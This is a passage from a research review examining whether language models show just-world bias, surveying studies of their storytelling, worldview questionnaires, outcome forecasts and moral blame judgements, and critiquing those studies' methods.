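Models also have trouble portraying wrongdoers. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this with Moral RolePlay, a benchmark of 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels range from paragons such as Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in *Les Misérables*, to villains such as Joffrey, the sadistic boy king in *Game of Thrones*. A model receives a character's profile and a scene, and plays the part. Another model then looks for lapses in character, each of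 which lowers a score that starts at 5.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the difficulty seems to begin with selfishness rather than cruelty. In a scene where two scheming rulers try to outwit each other, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and shoving, while GLM-4.6 wrote a contest of hints and false smiles.

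Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. The Claude models, which they consider strongly safety-trained, did rank low at playing villains despite ranking high as general chatbots. But the study included no base models, so it can't show that the problem began in post-training. Models also lost slightly more points on average when playing loyal paragons (3.43) than when playing cruel villains (3.33), which fits the explanation poorly because there is no obvious reason safety training would discourage loyalty.

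The benchmark measures how characters behave in a scene, not what happens to them afterwards, but the first could affect the second. Uriah Heep defrauds his employer for years because he seems humble. If a model wrote him as an open bully, the other characters would have good reason to suspect him, and the plot would naturally lead to his early exposure. Models might therefore punish fraud too reliably in their stories because the fraudsters they write are poor at deceiving people.

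### Why imitation is not a full explanation

If models write happy or moralising endings more often than human authors do, they cannot simply be copying fiction, because a faithful copy would have the human rate. One possible explanation is that models exaggerate whatever is already common. Suppose that 60% of human stories end happily, and that a model raises the probability of each kind of ending to the fourth power before rescaling them to add up to 100%:

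0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) ≈ 84%

The majority has grown from 60% to 84%, although the model has learned nothing new about endings. Some evidence suggests that models do converge on typical stories. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared human stories from an internet forum with two others written from the same prompt, one by a human and one by a model. The other human story was the closer match only 31% of the time. They concluded that the leading models write something like an average story, so their stories resemble many human ones but vary less.

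Exaggeration of this kind could explain why GPT-4 wrote so many "man in a hole" plots. It explains the other plots less easily, because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. A steady fall was about three times as common as a steady rise in the human films, but the rise was ten times as common as the fall in GPT-4's plots. The overall order could still reverse if a few kinds of opening strongly suggested a rise and none strongly suggested a fall, but a separate preference for happy outcomes seems more likely. Tian and colleagues suggest that this preference came from training on human ratings, which pushes models towards positive and helpful answers, though they did not test this.

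Another objection is that films may be the wrong baseline, since GPT-4 also learned from other kinds of stories and was perhaps imitating cheerful ones for children. Checking this requires access to a model's training text. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had that access for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used simple requests such as "Tell me a story" to collect 20,000 stories from four models, including a version of OLMo. About half of the stories featured a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

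Neither is common in human fiction. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, 2.7 times in contemporary novels and 4 times in the fiction in OLMo's pretraining text. In the stories used for OLMo's post-training, it appeared 53 times per million. Of those stories, 4% contained any of the 11 words most typical of the models' stories. The share rose from 3% in the example answers used first to 8% in the preference data and 11% in the final stage.

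Hamilton and Mimno traced words rather than endings, and they only speculate that post-training favours these stories because they are inoffensive. Still, their result suggests that what a model writes is an unreliable guide to what it read. If models punish every embezzler in their stories, the cause could be the thousands of novels in pretraining or a much smaller number of wholesome stories that post-training happened to reward.

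### Base models as storytellers

To separate these causes, researchers can compare a base model's stories with those of the assistant made from it. Li, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Narrative Flattening* (2026), using a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. They cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories at various points and had the base model and three later versions continue them. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in each sentence.

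| Main emotion | Human continuation | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

On this evidence, post-training, not pretraining, makes an assistant's fiction calm. The base model wrote more conflict than the human authors, and post-training reduced it to well below the human level. Three other model families changed in the same direction. Conflict, surprise or curiosity appeared in 55% to 68% of their base models' sentences and in 33% to 39% of their assistants' sentences, only slightly below the human figure of 41%.

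The base model's figures warrant some caution. It received only the unfinished story, whereas the assistants were also told to continue it to its conclusion in the same style. The base model's sentences averaged roughly 41 words, compared with 16 in the human continuations, so some of its text was probably poorly formed. Thennal D K and Hatzel left a smaller OLMo base model out of their own study because it couldn't write coherent stories or keep to the word limit.

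The emotion in a story is also a poor guide to whether its ending is just. A story full of conflict may end with the thief in prison or enjoying the stolen money. To learn whether post-training makes endings more just, researchers would have to code what happens to the characters in the base and assistant models' versions of the same story.

The effects of post-training also vary. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked several versions of a model through training and found that they lost variety at different stages. One version, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), kept nearly all of the base model's variety in creative writing. Nothing in its training rewarded creative writing, which suggests that what post-training rewards matters more than whether a model is post-trained at all.

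This comparison may become harder to interpret as stories written by models enter the training text of later ones. Russell and colleagues report that a detection program flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated. A future base model trained on such books could learn the habits of today's assistants before any post-training.

### What a story reveals about a model's beliefs

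A model's stories depend heavily on the request. In *Narrative Landscape* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026), models planned a story by choosing 20 elements from a list of 200. GPT-5 chose very different elements when told it was a hopeful writer who leaves readers uplifted than when told it was a cynical writer who shows good intentions backfiring. Its choices were about equally consistent across attempts in both roles. The difference between the roles reflects the instructions and is not evidence that GPT-5 believed the world was just in one and unjust in the other.

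Endings that a model writes without such instructions are better evidence of its habits, but not necessarily of its beliefs. People who ask for a story usually want to enjoy it, and post-training may have rewarded endings they liked.

Repeated just-world endings would show that a model has learned the pattern, but not that the pattern affects its answers about real people. *StoryScope* found a related habit in stories, a preference for settled conclusions, and a small study, *What Did They Mean?* (2026), hints that this habit extends beyond fiction. When models interpreted ambiguous social situations, only 9 of 72 responses left the situation ambiguous, and the others settled on a definite account or course of action. However, the models may have been trying to be helpful rather than following the logic of a plot, and interpreting a friend's remark is very different from predicting that a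 thief will be caught.

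## Testing what models believe and forecast about the real world

A model may write stories in which every thief goes to prison and still be accurate about how few burglaries real police solve. Researchers can check by asking it whether the world is fair or what will happen in a particular case. Several teams have asked models about the world in general, using questionnaires designed for people. Forecasting tests are also common, but they rarely compare the outcomes of right and wrong acts.

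### What models say about the world

For *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, a team based mainly at the University of Oxford gave two questionnaires to eight models from six companies, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.3. One was the short form of the Primals Inventory, which has 18 statements about what the world is generally like. Each model received one statement at a time and chose one of six replies, scored from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The answers give scores on four scales, and 5,171 adults had already taken the same test.

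The models as a group scored below the human mean on all four scales, although Claude Opus 5 came close on three. To see where the difference arose, the team also tested the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the assistant Meta made from it.

| Scale | A high score means the world is | Human mean | Base Llama | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | good overall | 3.35 | within the human range | below it |
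| Safe | safe and cooperative | 2.88 | within the human range | below it |
| Enticing | abundant and worth exploring | 3.83 | just below the human range | no reliable change |
| Alive | animate and purposeful | 3.01 | within the human range | below it |

The human sample consisted of volunteers, mostly American, so other groups of people might be closer to the models.

None of the 18 statements is about whether people get what they deserve. The closest are on the Alive scale, such as "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose". The belief in immanent justice that Piaget found in children requires events to have such a purpose. The models scored furthest below people on this scale, so they seem less inclined than people to see a hidden purpose in misfortune. But someone can reject the idea of such a purpose and still overestimate how often the police catch burglars.

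The second questionnaire has a question about which description best fits the distribution of fortune and misfortune in the world: just (people's fortunes are deserved or balance out), unjust (suffering falls mostly on people who don't deserve it) or random (there is no moral pattern). These answers correspond roughly to a positive, negative or zero moral outcome difference.

The paper does not discuss the models' usual answers to this question. When the team told the models that they were philosophers, the rates at which they chose "random" and "unjust" changed more than almost any others in the survey. A model could pick only one of the three answers, so the models were probably switching between these two, neither of which expresses a belief in a just world. When asked about political and economic systems, all eight models called them unjust.

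But the question about fortune and misfortune gives natural disasters and disease as examples. A model could answer "random" because of those examples and still believe, correctly, that stealing from an employer raises the risk of dismissal, or even believe, wrongly, that embezzlers always go to prison.

The comparison between the two versions of Llama suggests that post-training made the model's stated view of the world bleaker. The Oxford team proposes that a model trained to anticipate harm in many kinds of request may come to represent the world as less safe. However, they tested only one such pair and could not tell which part of post-training was responsible. In the OLMo experiments, post-training made a model's stories calmer. If both results hold for other models, post-training can make the same assistant write gentler fiction and describe the real world as harsher, so researchers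 could not infer its stated view of the world from its stories, or the reverse.

Training text can also change these answers. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, each on about 12,000 machine-written documents such as news articles and policy briefs. One set of documents claimed that people mostly use AI chatbots to help others, and another claimed that people mostly use them to exploit others. The documents were only about chatbot users, but they changed what the models said about the world in general. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of OLMo, the copy trained on documents about helpful users scored 2.5 on the Safe scale, and the copy trained on documents about exploitative users scored 1.4. The model's stated beliefs about users shifted even when the exploitative documents made up only 1% of the training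 text.

This result shows that a model can generalise from how one group of people behaves to how good or safe the world is. A model would have to generalise in a similar way for novels to change its beliefs about the real world. But these documents were all presented as non-fiction and stated their claim outright, so the result does not show that novels would have the same effect.

### Just-world questionnaires given to models

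In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, Cummins (2025) used a just-world questionnaire, but to test whether models can stand in for human respondents. The data came from 85 people who had rated six statements about whether people get what they deserve, as well as their gut feelings towards black and white Americans. Cummins then had nine models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, predict each person's answers.

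Cummins ran this test in 252 defensible ways, varying the model, its settings, how much information it received about each person, and whether it received the statements together or one by one. The correlation between predicted and real just-world scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.40. The predicted scores would have to move by an average of 19% of the scale's range to match the distribution of real scores, compared with 5% to match one random half of the human group to the other.

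The relationship between the two questionnaires was even less stable. Among the 85 people, just-world belief and a preference for white Americans correlated at 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One set-up with GPT-3.5 gave 0.24, very close to the human figure, but raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 1 to 1.5 changed this to −0.18. Some of the disagreement is due to the small human sample. When Cummins used one half of the people to estimate the correlation in the other half, the typical error was 0.24, only slightly smaller than the models' 0.26.

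A model's predictions of other people's answers also don't show how it would answer for itself. It could correctly predict that a respondent believes in a just world and still give the opposite answer when asked for its own view.

Older models were unreliable even when answering for themselves. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) turned 39 psychological questionnaires, including one about belief in an unjust world, into 693 yes-or-no questions. Adding a single space to the end of the prompt reduced the share of usable answers from Falcon-7B, a small model, from 100% to zero. GPT-4 was much steadier, but trivial changes in format reversed 5% to 12% of its answers. They also found that most models were inconsistent when a statement was reworded to mean its opposite. A model that agrees both that the world is fair and that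 it isn't would get a middling score on a balanced questionnaire, but a high score on one where every statement says the world is fair.

Newer models are less sensitive to wording. When the Oxford team paraphrased all 18 statements in the Primals Inventory, the models' average scores on the four scales hardly changed. Context still affected their scores. After two copies of a model had exchanged 60 messages with no assigned topic, their scores rose on all four scales, towards the human mean.

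Asking a model for a prediction instead of an opinion may not avoid the habits it learned in post-training either. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes what it calls "benevolence bias" to alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave acceptably. The researchers asked models to answer as themselves, to play a character, or to make a prediction. The form of the request changed the size of the bias but did not remove it.

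Even a stable low score might mostly reflect training to give considerate answers. A model is less likely to make a forecast just to be polite, and researchers can check the forecast against what happens.

### Asking for success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a bias in models' forecasts without knowing the right answers. They wrote 60 short scenarios about subjects such as exams, new businesses and exercise routines. They asked 16 models for the chance of success in each and, in a separate prompt, for the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. The benchmark's score, called skew, is the difference between the chance of success that a model gives and the chance of success that its other answer implies:

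skew = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure)

In one scenario, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and, when asked the other way round, a 20% chance of failing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so

skew = 72 − (100 − 20) = −8

Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Fourteen of the 16 models were optimistic, with averages from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic.

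The labels are questionable, because the formula can be rearranged:

skew = chance of success + chance of failure − 100

Swapping the two estimates makes no difference to this total. A model that gives success 80% and failure 30% has a skew of +10, and so does a model that gives success 30% and failure 80%. What the skew detects is whether a model overrates whichever outcome the question mentions. It cannot show by itself that a model favours the good outcome. Cho and Koshiyama also published the average estimates behind the skew for six models, from a smaller set of runs:

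| Model | Average chance of success | Average chance of failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models in the table rated failure more likely than success. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both estimates, which they distinguish from true optimism, but they still count it among the 14. We can't call the other models pessimistic either, because the students and shopkeepers are invented and nobody knows how often they would succeed.

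The skew is still useful as a measure of inconsistency, and post-training clearly affects it. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with the chat models made from them. Post-training raised the skew of all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points, and lowered that of all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Meta's training rewarded helpfulness while Alibaba's put more weight on truthfulness, but they did not test this. The drop improved Qwen3-14B, whose skew went from +16.1 to almost exactly zero, but it moved the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B further from zero, from −12.4 to −21.4.

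Llama 3.1 70B's skew rose from −3.1 to +12.2 after post-training, while its stated view of the world became bleaker. If a positive skew did mean optimism, post-training would have made the model's answers more pessimistic about the world in general and more optimistic about particular people. Another possible explanation is that the model simply learned to answer "likely" more often. The starting skew is uncertain because about 40% of the base model's replies weren't in the requested format and couldn't be used.

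Cho and Koshiyama tried two remedies that matter for forecasts about wrongdoing. The first was to include the true rate in the scenario, for example that a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants. All the models then reported that rate, and the skew disappeared. This shows only that models can repeat a number they have just read. Real cases also come with details, which can strongly affect estimates. When Cho and Koshiyama added one encouraging sentence to a scenario without a stated rate, estimates rose by 13 to 15 points, and one discouraging sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. A model given both a rate and such a detail might stay close to the rate or abandon it.

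The other remedy was a warning in the instructions that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and should correct for this. Cho and Koshiyama tried it only on GPT-5.4, whose average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. They say this removes about a third of the model's skew of +10, but the fraction is only approximate because they compare a change in the average estimate with a skew that combines two estimates.

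None of the benchmark's 60 scenarios varies whether someone acted rightly or wrongly. For example, none compares a student who cheats with one who studies. The benchmark therefore cannot measure just-world bias, even if we accept that it measures optimism. A model that overrates whatever outcome a question mentions would raise its forecasts for the dishonest and the honest bookkeeper alike, so this error would also largely cancel out of the moral outcome difference.

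Overconfidence does not cancel out in this way. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that five models overestimated the chance that their own answers to reasoning problems were correct. A model that was similarly overconfident about events might estimate true risks of 70% and 20% as 85% and 10%. The difference would grow from 50 to 75 percentage points even if the model had no moral bias.

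### Forecasts about right and wrong acts

In published work, no one appears to have asked models how likely a bad outcome is after comparable right and wrong acts and then checked the answers against real rates. Some studies come close in certain respects.

*Moral Stories* (2020) did vary the act, using short stories in which a person in a given situation either follows a social norm or breaks it. Models of the time wrote a consequence for each action, and human judges decided whether it was coherent and could plausibly follow. The models did worse with immoral actions, which the researchers took as a sign that pretraining had biased them towards moral behaviour. But plausibility is a weak test for just-world bias, because it is plausible both that a thief is caught and that a thief gets away. A model could have every thief caught and still get full marks.

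*Law in Silico* (2025) suggests an indirect way to estimate how much punishment a model expects. In the study, a language model played members of a society who decide whether to commit crimes. The crime rate rose sharply when the simulated people learned that offenders rarely get into trouble. It fell steadily as the stated punishment increased from minor penalties to years in prison. When the simulated people had no information about punishment, the crime rate was closest to the rate produced by punishments like those in the country's real laws.

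If a model behaves the same when given no information about punishment as when told to expect prison, perhaps its default assumption was already prison. That default would resemble the law fairly well. But the law sets the sentence for people who are caught, and deterrence also depends on how likely they are to be caught. The experiment's levels of punishment did not separate the two. The model may also have learned typical crime rates directly and reproduced them without any assumption about punishment.

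Researchers can check a model's forecasts against the real outcomes of court cases. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), a model used the documents filed in American lawsuits to forecast whether a case would end in a win, a loss or a settlement. It was right for about 60% of documents, while always choosing the most common outcome would have been right for 45%. When the model was most confident of a win or a loss, it was right at least 95% of the time.

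A just-world bias could be hidden in the two-fifths of cases that the model got wrong. If the model too often predicted a win for the more sympathetic side, more of its errors would favor that side, but the accuracy figure counts all errors alike. To detect the bias, somebody would have to read the filings and record which side had behaved badly, without knowing who won. Even then, a civil court may rule against an honest defendant, for example because a contract was badly drafted.

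*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models on harder cases, in which the judges had disagreed. The researchers summarised each case and asked the models which side should prevail. GPT-4o agreed with the court 54% of the time, Claude 3.5 53% and Gemini 1.5 46%, all close to chance. The models, which are now old, agreed with each other more often than with the court. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from similar text, or that the summaries favoured one side. A shared sense of which party deserved to win would have the same effect. However, the models were asked who *should* prevail, so this was a test of legal judgement and not strictly a forecast.

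General forecasting contests include questions about trials, resignations and sanctions, but the published analyses seldom separate these from other questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined three models' forecasts on 568 questions, sorted into technology, geopolitics, economics, health, and science and the environment. A question about whether a minister will be convicted of taking bribes would probably go under geopolitics, where forecasts about elections and wars would heavily outweigh it.

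Sorting the questions again by hand would take little work, but the results would need careful interpretation. The researchers flagged 27% of the questions because all three models answered them correctly with extreme confidence, which suggests that the models had learned the outcomes in training and were recalling them rather than forecasting. Contest questions also tend to be about scandals already in the news, in which prosecutors may have acted, so a high conviction rate among them would not apply to an undiscovered theft at a small firm. The questions rarely include the comparison case, a minister in the same position who refused the bribe.

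### How a model could deny justice and still predict it

Suppose a model disagrees with the statement that people get what they deserve, but gives nearly every embezzler described in its prompts a 90% chance of prison. There are several possible explanations, and the first involves no contradiction. A person can believe that illness, wealth and natural disasters are distributed without regard to merit and also believe that the police are very good at catching embezzlers. Only the belief about the police concerns embezzlers, and it is the only one of the two that would be a factual mistake.

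The model may also draw on different lessons from training to answer the two questions. A statement about whether people deserve what happens to them sounds like a moral test, and a considerate assistant will avoid agreeing with something that seems to blame the unfortunate. When asked for a probability, which sounds like a technical task, the model may rely on patterns in its pretraining text, including those from fiction.

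People show a similar split. In a 2019 experiment, participants were told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that somebody thought the man was more likely to be the doctor. Of the participants, 93% said the two were equally likely to be the doctor, and they rated the person who disagreed as unfair and unintelligent. Yet the experimenters found that people also judged the man more likely to be the doctor when they estimated the probabilities themselves. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) adapted the experiment for models. GPT-4o and a Claude model also condemned the person who favoured the man, and Claude mostly gave the lowest possible rating. The paper concludes that models share the human inconsistency. The example concerns gender rather than justice, but it shows why a disapproving answer to a questionnaire is poor evidence of what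 the respondent would forecast.

A model's answers to related questions may also contradict each other. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that researchers usually put each question to a model separately, and that models then break even simple rules of logic. In its example, a forecaster gives one event a 50% chance and a second event a 40% chance, although the first cannot happen without the second. A model would make the same mistake if it rated a conviction as more likely than a criminal charge. If two forecasts about the same case can conflict, a general opinion about fairness may well have no influence on any of them.

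A model's choices can also be inconsistent with its forecasts. Kumar and colleagues had their models play a game in which each starts with $10 and may send some or all of it to another player. The amount sent is tripled, and the other player decides how much to return. When the other player was an AI user with a record of generous returns, the models trained on exploitative users and those trained on helpful users both predicted that sending the full $10 would bring back about $15, a gain of $5. But the models trained on exploitative users sent $3.70 on average, compared with $8.60 for those trained on helpful users.

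It is unclear which answer, if any, should count as the model's belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who argue that a belief should be accurate, coherent, uniform across situations and useful to the model in deciding what to do. A single reply to a questionnaire cannot show all four. More encouragingly, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that even weaker models act in many situations as though they had a consistent degree of belief, and that the probabilities they state are a useful guide to its direction, though not to its exact value. If so, a large gap between a model's forecasts for honest and dishonest bookkeepers would be evidence about its beliefs, but a gap of a few points might not be.

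*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a way to check whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. Suppose a model gives each of 100 suspected embezzlers a 60% chance of conviction, then decides in a separate prompt whether a bank should lend to each of them. If the 60% were everything the model believed about their chances of conviction, its lending decisions could not be related to who was later convicted. If it refused loans more often to those later convicted than to the others, it must have been using information that its stated probabilities left out. The test requires real cases that have known outcomes and did not appear in the model's training data.

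A simpler check, which involves no decisions, is to ask a model what share of known embezzlers are convicted, and then ask for the chance of conviction in each of many real cases, described one at a time. Suppose the cases were a fair sample of those the general question covered. If the model put the overall share at 40% but its forecasts for the individual cases averaged 80%, the two answers could not both be right. This would suggest that the model had learned the rate but failed to apply it when it read about a particular person.

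## Testing how models judge wrongdoers, helpers and victims

Researchers can look for just-world reasoning in a model's moral judgements by testing whether they depend on luck, even though no court record can show that a model blames somebody too much. Suppose two bookkeepers each forget to lock the office safe, and a burglar happens to visit only one of the firms that night. A model with a just-world bias might say that the unlucky bookkeeper brought the theft on herself, or that she must be a bad person in other ways. It might call her mistake worse than the other bookkeeper's, although both did the same thing. It might also divide everyone involved into good and bad, treating the burglar as purely greedy and the neighbour who calls the police as purely kind.

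Matched vignettes that differ only in luck can reveal much about how a model judges people. Being burgled is no evidence of whether a bookkeeper is honest or kind, so adding a burglary to her story should not raise or lower a model's rating of her character. Whether luck should affect blame is more debatable, since many legal systems punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even if the only difference was the attacker's aim.

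### Victims and bad luck

Lerner and Simmons's students thought less of a woman who was going to suffer, but language models seem more inclined to rate someone favorably for having suffered, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models from 2025 to rate the trustworthiness and moral character of Lucia, a student who lends her iPad to a classmate. Lucia behaves identically in both versions of the story, but the classmate returns the iPad in one and breaks it in the other. On a 9-point scale, people rate the victim in such a story about 0.5 points higher than the same character unharmed. The models rated Lucia higher when her iPad was broken, by between 0.5 points (DeepSeek V3.1) and 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

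The study also included a case of sexual assault. People rate the victim's character 0.9 points lower if she first consented to sex and then wanted to stop. The models did not rate her lower, but the evidence is limited. Only two versions of ChatGPT 5 gave usable answers for both kinds of victim, and both gave each victim the maximum score of 9, which could hide a small difference. Every average in the study came from about ten answers.

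These results are evidence against victim blaming, but not necessarily against the influence of stories. One explanation of the effect in people is that thinking well of victims motivates others to help them and to punish whoever hurt them. For models, another possible explanation is that heroines in stories often suffer before their lives improve, as Cinderella does under her stepmother before she marries the prince. A model that had learned this pattern might rate Lucia's character more highly because she suffered, and might also predict that good things will happen to her later. A researcher could test this by asking models to predict what will happen to Lucia as well as rate her character.

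Lucia did nothing to cause her bad luck, but judgements are harder when people have contributed to their own misfortune. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models a case in which two patients need the same kidney. One has no history of harmful habits, while the other has drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. Seven of the models answered both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 configurations. On a 5-point scale of responsibility for the behaviour, people rated the second patient 4.42 on average, and the models 4.43.

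Most people gave the kidney to the patient with no harmful habits, but the models usually chose at random, with the explanation that deciding by behaviour would be unfair. They were also much less likely than people to blame the other patient for going without a kidney. When that patient had had no access to information about the health risks, the models lowered their responsibility ratings more than people did.

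In a story with a just-world ending, the drinker would presumably be denied the kidney. The models agreed that the drinker had behaved badly but did not punish the drinker for it, which contradicts the idea that they expect, or want, everybody to get what they deserve. Extended reasoning widened this gap between blame and punishment, raising most models' ratings of responsibility and, if anything, making random allocation more common. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models' preference for random allocation is a stable commitment rather than a failure to think the case through.

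Other evidence suggests that models can still be unfair to victims. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study in which models acting as mock jurors, like people, believed more strongly in a defendant's guilt when the alleged crime had been reported sooner. This would put a victim who waited before going to the police at a disadvantage. However, doubting an accusation is different from blaming the accuser, and jurors may doubt a late accusation because they think memories fade.

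Models may also wrongly blame people who blame themselves. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested how small changes to a narrator's account affect a model's verdict about who is to blame. Adding self-critical remarks reversed 11.4% of verdicts and moved blame towards the narrator, while attempts at self-justification tended to backfire. A model may reasonably treat an admission as evidence, but victims of fraud or abuse often blame themselves without good reason, and a model that believes them would blame them even if it had no just-world bias.

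### Judging an act by how it turned out

Philosophers call it moral luck when someone seems to deserve more or less blame because of something outside their control. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń report ten experiments with 2,043 participants. People judged harm to have been more probable once it had happened, and then judged the person who caused it to be more negligent and more culpable. Nobes et al. (2023) likewise found that people blame accidental wrongdoers more after a bad outcome mainly because they infer that the wrongdoers were more negligent.

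That inference can be sensible. If a burglar finds the safe open on the one night the bookkeeper forgets to lock it, perhaps the neighbourhood is dangerous, and she should have known. Nobes et al. discuss whether people are updating their judgements rationally or showing hindsight bias. To separate the two, an experimenter has to state the risk beforehand, so that the outcome adds no information about it.

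Early chatbots were highly sensitive to outcomes. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023), Almeida, Nunes and colleagues repeated eight studies from moral and legal psychology on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people. One of the studies tested hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility, and its effect was much larger in the models than in people, according to Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026).

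Nakayashiki's own experiment tested how 11 recent models choose between software tools, not how they assign blame. In each of 256 invented tasks, a log showed that one tool had worked in 80% to 93% of at least 180 runs, and the other in 50% to 70%. The model read about one more run, whose success or failure the experimenter had chosen, and wrote down a lesson from it. A fresh copy of the model then saw the log, the new result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

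After the better tool failed by chance, the models switched to the worse one in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Qwen 3.8 Max switched in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, compared with 18 when it did not. Most of the 18-point effect could therefore have come from a reasonable suspicion that the better tool had broken.

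A just-world bias should also make a poor choice look wise after a lucky success, but the experiment found almost no sign of this. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the models chose it in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The instructions may explain why chance failures had a larger effect, because after a failure they called for recovery procedures, which encouraged the model to recommend a change. When Nakayashiki used the same instruction after success and failure, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change, the rate of switching after a chance failure fell to 3.1%.

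A bad outcome also makes a story more upsetting, and this alone may affect a model's judgement. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to descriptions of moral situations. Negative emotions generally made the models judge the behaviour less acceptable, and positive ones more acceptable. The added emotions reversed up to 20% of verdicts, though the effect was weaker in more capable models. People's judgements showed no such systematic shift.

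*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that emotional pictures and stories with no bearing on a moral question could shift models' answers by 30% or more. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), artificially induced anger tended to make models with extended reasoning assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment for acts such as drunk driving. Without extended reasoning, the effect sometimes disappeared or reversed. So a model that blamed the burgled bookkeeper more than the lucky one might be responding to the distress in the story rather than reasoning that bad things happen to bad people.

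Models can also judge people by what they achieve rather than how hard they try. The experiments in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, involved two game-show contestants trying to lift a box. Each had a strength from 1 to 10 and used some fraction of it. When both used half their strength and failed, people blamed them about equally, but three older OpenAI models put more blame on the weaker contestant, who had applied less force.

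Being weak is bad luck, so this comes close to blaming the unlucky. It also contradicts most moral tales, which praise honest effort more than natural strength. If the models had taken their standards from such stories, they should have favoured the contestant who tried harder. The simplest explanation may be that the force each contestant produced was stated as a number, and the models used that number.

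### The doctor who reports a colleague

People may report wrongdoing out of principle, ambition or spite, and often for several reasons at once. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) tests how models interpret these motives. In its scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper.

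In earlier research, 867 people rated 12 statements about the doctor's motives on a scale from 1 to 6. The statements covered duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague. Wu and Shi gave the same statements to Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, and to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Each model answered as 200 simulated respondents for each version of the doctor's decision. The table shows how far the models' average ratings of the doctor who reports were above or below the human averages. Gemma's range for the wish to harm also includes the doctor who keeps quiet.

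| Motive | Gemma compared with people | Claude models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 |
| Duty | −0.08 to +1.36 | −0.4 to +1.21 |
| Self-interest | −1.24 to −0.87 | −1.46 to −0.10 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | −0.97 to −0.47 | −1.71 to −0.08 |

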